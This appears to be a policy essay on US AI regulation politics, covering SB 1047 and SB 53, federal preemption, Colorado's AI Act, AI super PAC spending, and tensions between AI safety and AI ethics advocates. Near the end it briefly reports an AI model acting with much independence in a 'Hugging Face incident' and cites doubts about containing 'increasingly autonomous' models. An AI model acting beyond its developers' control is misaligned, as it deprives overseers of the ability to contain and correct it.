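Opponents of California's SB 1047 used nearly all of these arguments in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer over a disaster that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

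Meta, Google, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator opposed the bill. So did the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and some Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They said it would harm start-ups, academic researchers and open-source developers. The objection about direct costs was weak, since hardly any start-up or university laboratory was spending $100 million on training a model. The concern about open-source models was more serious, because a developer would have remained responsible for many of the copies that others had altered.

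Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, accepted amendments in August. Under one of them, anyone who spent at least $10 million altering a model would take over responsibility for the result. Others dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but most of the other opponents did not change their minds.

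Supporters said the bill would protect the public from catastrophe. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, as did more than a hundred employees of AI companies. More than a hundred people in film and television joined the actors' union in asking Governor Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

His veto message did mention innovation and the state's many leading AI companies, but his main objection was almost the opposite of the one about start-ups. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. Opponents' arguments can evidently help defeat a bill without convincing the person who vetoes it.

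Newsom then asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to advise on rules for advanced models. Wiener based SB 53 partly on their report, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, requires reports of serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. It drops the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and special liability for disasters.

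SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold meant that its main duties could no longer plausibly harm start-ups. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Li, who had opposed SB 1047, helped shape the advice behind it. Chamber of Progress still warned that the law would discourage future entrepreneurs, so opponents could claim harm to a sympathetic group that the law did not cover. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, the youth-led AI policy group Encode and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53 as well. Because SB 53 also demanded far less than SB 1047, nobody can say how much of the calmer reception was due to the threshold.

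### Four groups and a promise

Sponsors of preemption have also tried exempting particular groups, but to divide their opponents. Suppose a bill overrides every state AI law, which gives parents, musicians, civil rights groups and unions a reason to fight it. If the sponsor exempts child safety laws, a parents' group that cares only about children no longer has a reason to oppose the bill, and the remaining opponents can no longer cite the victims legislators least like to vote against. The sponsor gives up overriding a few laws and keeps the rest of the bill. This works only if the parents trust the exemption and have no other objection.

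The conservative lawyer Mike Davis demanded such exemptions openly. In South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*, he said that technology companies had first wanted "total amnesty" and that they would get no preemption without dealing with children, conservatives, communities and creators. Sacks's four Cs were child safety, communities, creators and censorship. He promised that states could still regulate child safety and local AI infrastructure, but he considered copyright a federal matter and thought Washington would prevent censorship better than the states. By March 2026 he had added competitiveness, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). Competitiveness is a reason for preemption, whereas the other four were concessions to people who feared it.

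The promises changed between the executive order and the framework, and they were unequal from the start:

| Promised to | Executive order, December 2025 | White House framework, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | The proposal to Congress may not override state child-safety laws | Parental controls and age checks; states keep "generally applicable" laws that protect children |
| Communities | The proposal may not override state laws on data centres, except general permitting reforms | Households should not pay for data centres' electricity; states keep their zoning laws |
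| Creators | A general promise to respect copyright; no exemption for state laws | Courts decide whether training on copyrighted work is lawful; Congress considers collective licensing and a right against digital replicas |
| People who fear censorship | A general promise to prevent censorship; no exemption for state laws | Officials may not pressure AI companies to change content for partisan reasons |

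Within a week of the order, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group against sexual abuse, pointed out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* that the order's exemption for child safety limits only what the president's advisers may propose to Congress. The Justice Department could still sue a state over a child-safety law, and the Commerce Department could withhold broadband money. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Jenner & Block, also called the wording ambiguous in their briefing *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. They noted that a bipartisan group of governors and attorneys general had objected beforehand, and that the order seemed designed to reassure them.

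In *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, Brad Carson (2026), the president of ARI, attacked the March framework group by group. He argued that its exemption for generally applicable laws protects the wrong laws. A state could punish someone for sharing images of child abuse but could not check whether a company had trained a model on them. He compared this to letting families sue an airline after a crash while forbidding anyone to test the plane. If he is right, California's Adam's Law, which requires companies to assess companion chatbots before release, would be at risk.

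Carson also thought that leaving copyright to the courts would set badly paid artists against companies with unlimited money. On electricity, he objected that a company that pays for its own power still drives up the price of transmission lines, fuel and land. Carson is a campaigner who leads the Public First network, which spent money against the industry's candidates in 2026. But the framework's text supports his reading on the main point, since it would stop states from regulating AI development at all.

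The administration argued in its defence that parents should be in charge. Sacks said the framework would help them protect their children online, and The Daily Signal quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, praising the "really important controls" that parents would have. Kratsios also wanted Congress to set specific standards, not ambiguous ones, and the framework accordingly warns Congress against "open-ended liability". Advocates of a broad duty of care think that companies will change a dangerous product only if they might have to pay for the harm it does. Parental controls also do nothing for a child whose parents don't know which chatbot he or she uses.

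### Did the named groups leave?

Transformer's reporters read the framework as an attempt to split the loose alliance worried about AI along party lines. The framework covered child safety and data centres, which matter to Republican voters, and left out algorithmic bias, loss of control, biological weapons and large-scale job losses. If the attempt had worked, groups that speak for children and artists would probably have left the campaign against preemption, while civil rights and AI safety groups stayed.

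The three letters that Demand Progress organised show nearly the reverse. Most of the parents' groups signed again in June 2026, and more arts groups signed than before. Most of the civil rights, women's and disability groups, whom the White House had offered nothing, did not sign again. The June letter concerned a different bill, so their absence may have nothing to do with the framework. Still, there is no sign that the promises drew away the groups they were meant for. NCOSE responded to the order by asking its supporters to write to the Justice and Commerce departments.

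Doubts about the promise probably explain part of this. Carson reports that after making the promise, the White House resisted child-safety bills in Utah and Florida. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of onerous state laws by 11 March, which would have shown whether child-safety laws were included, but it had not done so by late June. Parents' groups were also winning in state legislatures and had little reason to give that up for a recommendation to Congress. When Representatives Obernolte and Trahan later wrote much wider exemptions into a bill, at least one digital rights group changed sides.

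The exemptions had more effect on Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped to sink the 2025 moratorium because its exemptions were too weak. In March 2026 she released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would override conflicting state laws. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, she promoted it as a way to protect children, creators and communities and to guard against censorship. In *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations*, Duball mentions reports that the White House had worked closely with Blackburn.

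Her draft, however, included the duty of care that the framework avoided, as well as reporting rules for developers of advanced models, and it would have ended online platforms' legal protection for what their users post. An exemption gave her a reason to support preemption in principle, but she asked for more in return than the White House wanted to give.

### Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

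Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024 despite reservations, treated nearly everyone as a potential victim. It would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, healthcare and similar matters. Trump singled out the act in his order, saying it might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

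The argument makes more sense for predictions than for chatbots. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 800 in one group and 600 in the other would repay it. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 800 and 600. To approve equal numbers, it would have to lend to 200 people who wouldn't repay, refuse 200 who would, or do some of each. Any rule requiring equal results would therefore make the lender's decisions less accurate.

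Colorado's law covered only unlawful discrimination, and civil rights law often allows a practice with unequal effects if a business can show it is necessary. Lenders also predict from past records, which may reflect earlier discrimination, so correcting for it can make a model more accurate. The strongest version of the president's complaint is that a cautious company might still equalize outcomes across groups to avoid a lawsuit.

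The courts never had to settle the matter. Legislators had already delayed the law until June 2026. Andy Jung, a lawyer who favours federal preemption, describes what followed in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later the court blocked the law. Legislators then moved to replace it with a narrower one, which Jung expected Polis to sign. He doubted that this approach would work widely, because each lawsuit can attack only one law and the department had relied on a private company to bring this case.

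The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump's warning. Much of what they passed covered a particular product or decision, such as companion chatbots for children, deepfakes, patient care or dismissals. Legislators had practical reasons to write narrow laws. Colorado's law had millions of potential beneficiaries, but few of them knew of any harm and could testify, while employers, lenders, landlords and insurers all knew that it applied to them. A law on chatbots gives an opposing coalition fewer industries to recruit from.

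Targeted laws also leave gaps. A chatbot law does not help a tenant rejected by an algorithm. The lawsuit may also partly explain the pattern, since a state that had watched Colorado might reasonably choose a subject the president had promised to leave alone.

### What the election advertisements were about

Opponents and supporters of regulation both tried to influence the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future, which wants light rules and a national law that overrides state laws, received $25 million from each founder of Andreessen Horowitz and large sums from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million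 to a non-profit affiliated with Public First. WYSU (2026) describes the non-profit as opposed to freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go to elections, but its chief executive gave $1 million of his own to Public First.

The arguments against state rules were usually about small firms, but people with very large stakes paid for the campaign, as Olson's theory would predict. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Meta and Google provided most of the more than $20 million that AI interests had put into state races by August.

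Voters heard little about who might be harmed by AI or its regulation. Political Bytes (2026) summarised reporting from February that the advertisements focused on immigration and health care and rarely mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that AI-linked groups with names such as Defending Our Values PAC spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven congressional candidates in Texas, and that some of their advertisements did not mention AI.

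The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who helped write the state's law on advanced AI, was running for Congress. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries was for or against him. NBC News quotes a Leading the Future affiliate attacking him because his former employer, the data company Palantir, had worked for the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Bores said he had left over that work, and one of Palantir's founders was a supporter of Leading the Future. Public First's affiliate replied that "right-wing billionaires" thought they could buy the seat. Leading the Future's affiliate was appealing to Democrats' concern for immigrants, and Public First's to their concern for voters like themselves.

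Leading the Future spent over $8 million opposing Bores, who came second to Micah Lasher, another supporter of regulation who also campaigned on AI safety. Bores thought the spending had raised interest in AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Leading the Future then avoided most close races. Its only large spending on a competitive seat was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname tied Graham to a harm from AI that voters already recognised, which the expensive advertisements had not done. However, Democrats won nearly everywhere that night, including in states that usually vote Republican, so the nickname may have made no difference.

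The same swing makes it hard to judge the pro-safety side. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that pro-safety groups "won big" while the industry's failed. Stan cites a tally of the closest races in which most Republicans lost, whichever side had supported them. Both accounts can be true, since Public First has an arm for each party and the Democrats it supported were on the winning side. Overall win rates are even less informative, because a committee can raise its rate by giving money to candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted $250 million from the cryptocurrency and AI industries together and found that most of the money in competitive races went to losers.

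Hashim did not think AI had decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggest in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI mattered through other issues, such as the economy and a feeling that the government serves the wealthy. They expect the winners to divide over AI because many different kinds of Democrats won, some owing more to voters angry about data centres and others to voters afraid for their jobs.

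## AI safety and AI ethics advocates as allies and rivals

The campaign for tighter AI rules was divided long before the 2026 election. AI ethics advocates usually speak for people existing systems have already harmed, such as job applicants rejected by a biased program. AI safety advocates usually speak for everyone, because a catastrophe could harm everyone, and some also count the people who would never be born as a result. Both camps want to restrain the same few companies, but ethics advocates have often accused safety advocates of drawing attention away from people who need help now.

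### The pause letter and the reply

The quarrel became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if a pause could not happen quickly. It asked whether people should let machines spread untruth, whether they should automate all jobs, and whether they should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace them. A reader could take the first question seriously and think the last one absurd. The letter has since collected 31,810 signatures.

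The first footnote of the open letter calling for an AI pause cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), which covers the biases, environmental costs and other present harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, its listed authors, objected within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their statement. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and steered people towards imaginary dangers. They wanted people to focus on AI companies, which they accused of exploitative practices, centralising power and increasing inequality.

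The two sides therefore differed less about remedies than about who was harmed and who was to blame. In Stone's terms, the letter presented the danger mainly as something that might happen to humanity if a technology got out of control, while the reply described a wrong that particular people were committing. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations" and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

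The critics also disliked the philosophy they saw behind the letter. Axbom (2023) reproduces a passage in which they called FLI a "longtermist organization". Longtermists give great moral weight to the people of the distant future, partly because there could be so many of them. On that view, preventing extinction can outweigh almost any present injustice. The letter did not mention people not yet born, so the critics were attributing a motive. Mitchell made a more personal complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, describing ignoring active harms as "a privilege that some of us don't have".

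The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers also concerned it deeply, and that these harms and the risks of more powerful systems were "not mutually exclusive challenges". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the letter cited, took a position between FLI and its critics. She told Reuters that AI could already make nuclear war and climate change more dangerous without reaching human-level intelligence.

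The argument continued that May with Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023), in which 16 women and non-binary experts, many from the Global South, criticised the media for relying on wealthy white men to explain the dangers of AI. Three weeks later, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which made it easier for critics to suspect that talk of extinction served the companies' interests.

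Some people were already trying to combine the two concerns. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes a working group that included Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, as saying that present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention. In October 2023, FLI and the youth group Encode Justice, now Encode, published a joint letter on licensing AI whose title named both kinds of harm.

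### What frightening headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines about AI's existential risks, each with a short introduction. Another read only about its immediate harms, a third read only about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

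Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later studies they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be. The existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The rating for immediate harms did not fall, and in the first study it rose by 0.18. Even after reading about extinction, participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

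The second study had one contrary result. The existential headlines lowered the rating of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the larger third study and found a rise of 0.11 points. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a real drop of 0.42 points is unlikely.

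The experiments are good evidence that reading alarming news once doesn't stop people from thinking about bias or job losses. But Hoes and Gilardi asked everyone about immediate harms, including the people who had just read about extinction, which reminded them of the subject. People who read about extinction on a front page get no such reminder. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas.

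### Money and lawmakers' attention

The charge of distraction is more plausible for institutions than for survey respondents, because a foundation has to divide a fixed budget, while a person can become more worried about two things at once. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered the charge against institutions in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and found little support for it. Most of them are philosophers, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has a stake in the answer.

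Swoboda and colleagues divided the charge into claims about investment, executives, companies' messages and legislation. Critics say that warnings about all-powerful machines attract investors. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think that the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the concern about AI. They add that executives in other industries, such as tobacco, gained influence by playing down risks. They also point out that Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks.

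The Californian example shows that lawmakers did not forget present harms, but not how many laws on biased hiring software they would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might require developers to clean their training data, which would do little to prevent loss of control over AI.

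*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation. The article argues that neither camp's account fits poorer countries well. On this argument, "humanity" is less inclusive than it sounds, because the wealthy people who speak for it may overlook suffering elsewhere.

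### Researchers who seldom work together

The divide also shows in co-authorship. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations between authors with at least two of the selected papers stayed within one camp.

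More researchers fall between the camps than this suggests. Of the 4,564 authors, 51 per cent had a mixed record, because a single paper that matched keywords from both lists was enough to count as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 53 per cent when they assigned the labels at random, so most of this dependence on a few people is ordinary in networks of co-authors. Their clearest evidence of separation is that five steps from co-author to co-author connected only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

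Roytburg and Miller think two complaints keep the camps apart. Ethics researchers complain that safety concerns are a distraction. Safety researchers and engineers object that words such as "justice" and "inclusivity" are hard to turn into instructions for building a model.

Few AI safety and AI ethics researchers argue with each other in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, and sorted them by how they dealt with the other field. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Researchers tried to discredit the other field's approach in only 32 papers, 26 of which were ethics papers. Another 72 papers presented both fields' concerns without examining how they interact, and 59 contained serious joint work.

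Disengagement doesn't necessarily mean hostility, since someone who studies how a robot copes with unfamiliar surroundings has no particular reason to discuss racism. The categories are also approximate. A language model scored the papers, and the researchers checked 272 by hand. Their scores matched the model's only moderately at first, and they changed some of their own after reading its explanations.

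Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the two fields should work on shared problems without trying to merge their communities or philosophies. One problem is whether tests of AI systems measure what developers say they do, which researchers in both fields doubt. Another is that safeguards can interfere with each other. For example, some methods of making a model less toxic have made it treat marginalised groups less accurately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also recommend joint work on public oversight, including audits and incident reports. Among papers that did serious joint work, 13 of 38 safety papers and one of 21 ethics papers took up oversight. Campaigners in both camps ask for audits but have so far had little joint research to draw on.

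### Agreement without shared reasons

Allies can often agree on a measure without agreeing on why it is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement" in a 1995 article of that name. For example, two judges may agree that a sentence is too harsh, although one thinks punishment should deter crime and the other thinks it should fit the offence. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed the same approach for AI policy, suggesting that people concerned with near-term problems and those concerned with long-term ones could cooperate on selected projects and keep their different outlooks.

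If a bill opened the largest AI models to outside testers, an ethics group might support it to find discrimination, and a safety group to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The two groups could back the bill together, as the actors' union and AI scientists both backed SB 1047. They would disagree again when an agency that can afford only ten tests had to choose which ones to run. Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people share a general principle but disagree about what it requires.

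In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything. The ban would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. The institute now counts 134,015 signatures. Early signatories included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

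The superintelligence statement is close to Sunstein's first kind of agreement because people can sign it for different reasons, such as fear of extinction, mass unemployment or an offence against God. But every signer has to accept that superintelligence is a real enough prospect to be worth banning, and the critics of 2023 had called "powerful digital minds" imaginary. Critics who still think so would gain little from a ban and might feel that signing the statement would advertise the companies' products.

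### A declaration with 33 principles

FLI's next effort covered many more issues. About 90 people met in New Orleans in January 2026, according to HumanXAI's *A Roadmap for AI, If Anyone Will Listen* (2026), and the organisers did not invite the AI companies. In March they released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose 33 principles include the ban on superintelligence. Others concern monopolies, companion chatbots that exploit children, labels on AI-generated content, legal liability and criminal penalties for some executives.

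Its preamble describes a "race to replace" people as creators, carers, companions and workers, so an actor, a nurse and a parent can each find a reason to sign. It also criticises an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The critics of 2023 had associated FLI with such ideas, but here the institute sided with people who oppose them. The preamble presents the victims as people living now, along with their families, jobs and faith, and hardly mentions unborn generations.

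The list of supporters is unusually broad. It includes the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Public Citizen, Encode, and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt AI development. Megan Garcia, whose son died after using a chatbot, signed alongside Bannon, Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. So did Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who had argued in 2023 that the real danger lay with the corporations controlling AI. Supporters did not all describe the harm in the same way. In the release by Hardin (2026), *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies explained his support by accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" against families, a description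 that trade unionists would not usually use.

But none of the 33 principles mentions discrimination or biased decisions, the concerns with which much of AI ethics began. The principles do cover privacy, corporate power and accountability, which also matter to ethics advocates, but none is specifically about the people the Stochastic Parrots paper was written to defend. Neither DAIR nor UnidosUS, which signed all three letters against preemption, is among the organisations listed. They may not have been asked, and nobody has published an account of the drafting. But a principle on racial bias would probably have been hard to agree with some of the conservatives, several of whose allies regard such rules as censorship.

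Many of the principles are general enough to leave the difficult choices for later. Project Liberty Institute signed "in strong support" but added that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy. This is Sunstein's second kind of agreement, which is easy to join because it commits nobody to a particular bill. FLI's own poll of 1,004 likely voters found that 83 per cent agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, a principle hardly any company would dispute.

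Still, some of the declaration's signers, including Bannon and the AFT's president, met again at the Pro-Human Assembly in September, and FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign for AI rules. In Levi and Murphy's account, enduring coalitions need committed resources. FLI, a safety organisation, supplied much of them here, so the alliance may last only as long as FLI pays for it.

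### Suing over the companies' own warnings

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco in November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

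Public Citizen has a long record of opposing corporate power, so it came to this position from the ethics side of the argument. If an executive keeps building a product they think could kill everyone, a consumer group can call that an unfair practice whether or not the executive is right. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* had already accused AI companies of warning about cyberattacks while fighting safeguards. The critics of 2023 thought frightening predictions helped the companies, but the plaintiffs are trying to use those predictions as evidence against the companies.

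Unlike the signatories of a joint letter, private plaintiffs in such a case must generally have lost money or property under Californian law. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that the staff time an organisation spends responding to an unfair practice can count as such a loss. The plaintiffs may therefore need to show a small loss of their own before they can argue about a danger to the public.

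### Objections to joining forces

Ethics advocates have reason to fear "superficial co-optation" by safety groups, which is Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's term for one side mentioning the other's concerns without changing its own priorities. The declaration's lack of a principle on discrimination suggests that the danger is real. A defender of the declaration could reply that its rules on liability and independent oversight would also help victims of discrimination, and that an organisation can sign one statement and campaign separately for its own bills. The second point is weaker for a group with two or three staff, which may have to choose between the two.

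Others may refuse to join a coalition because of who else is in it. A civil rights group whose members distrust Bannon could lose donors by appearing beside him, and a conservative church could lose members by working with a progressive ally. The campaign against preemption partly avoided this problem because its conservative supporters wrote their own letters.

The objection that an alliance lends credibility to hype is now weaker. In 2023, people could reasonably doubt that AI systems would soon act with much independence. Since then, a model has done so in the Hugging Face incident, and Public Citizen itself has referred to incidents that raised doubts about containing "increasingly autonomous" models. The critics' point about responsibility has held up better, because people at a company built that model and chose how to test it.

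The FrameWorks Institute advises calming fears of AI taking over. Allies who disagree about that advice can still speak separately to their own audiences, but on some questions no wording of a bill will suit both camps. Safety advocates often want to stop developers from publishing the most capable models for anyone to alter, because a malicious user could remove the safeguards. Many ethics advocates worry more about a few companies controlling the technology, and see published models as a protection against that. A joint letter can leave the subject out, but a legislator drafting a law on those models has to decide whether to restrict publication, and how far.
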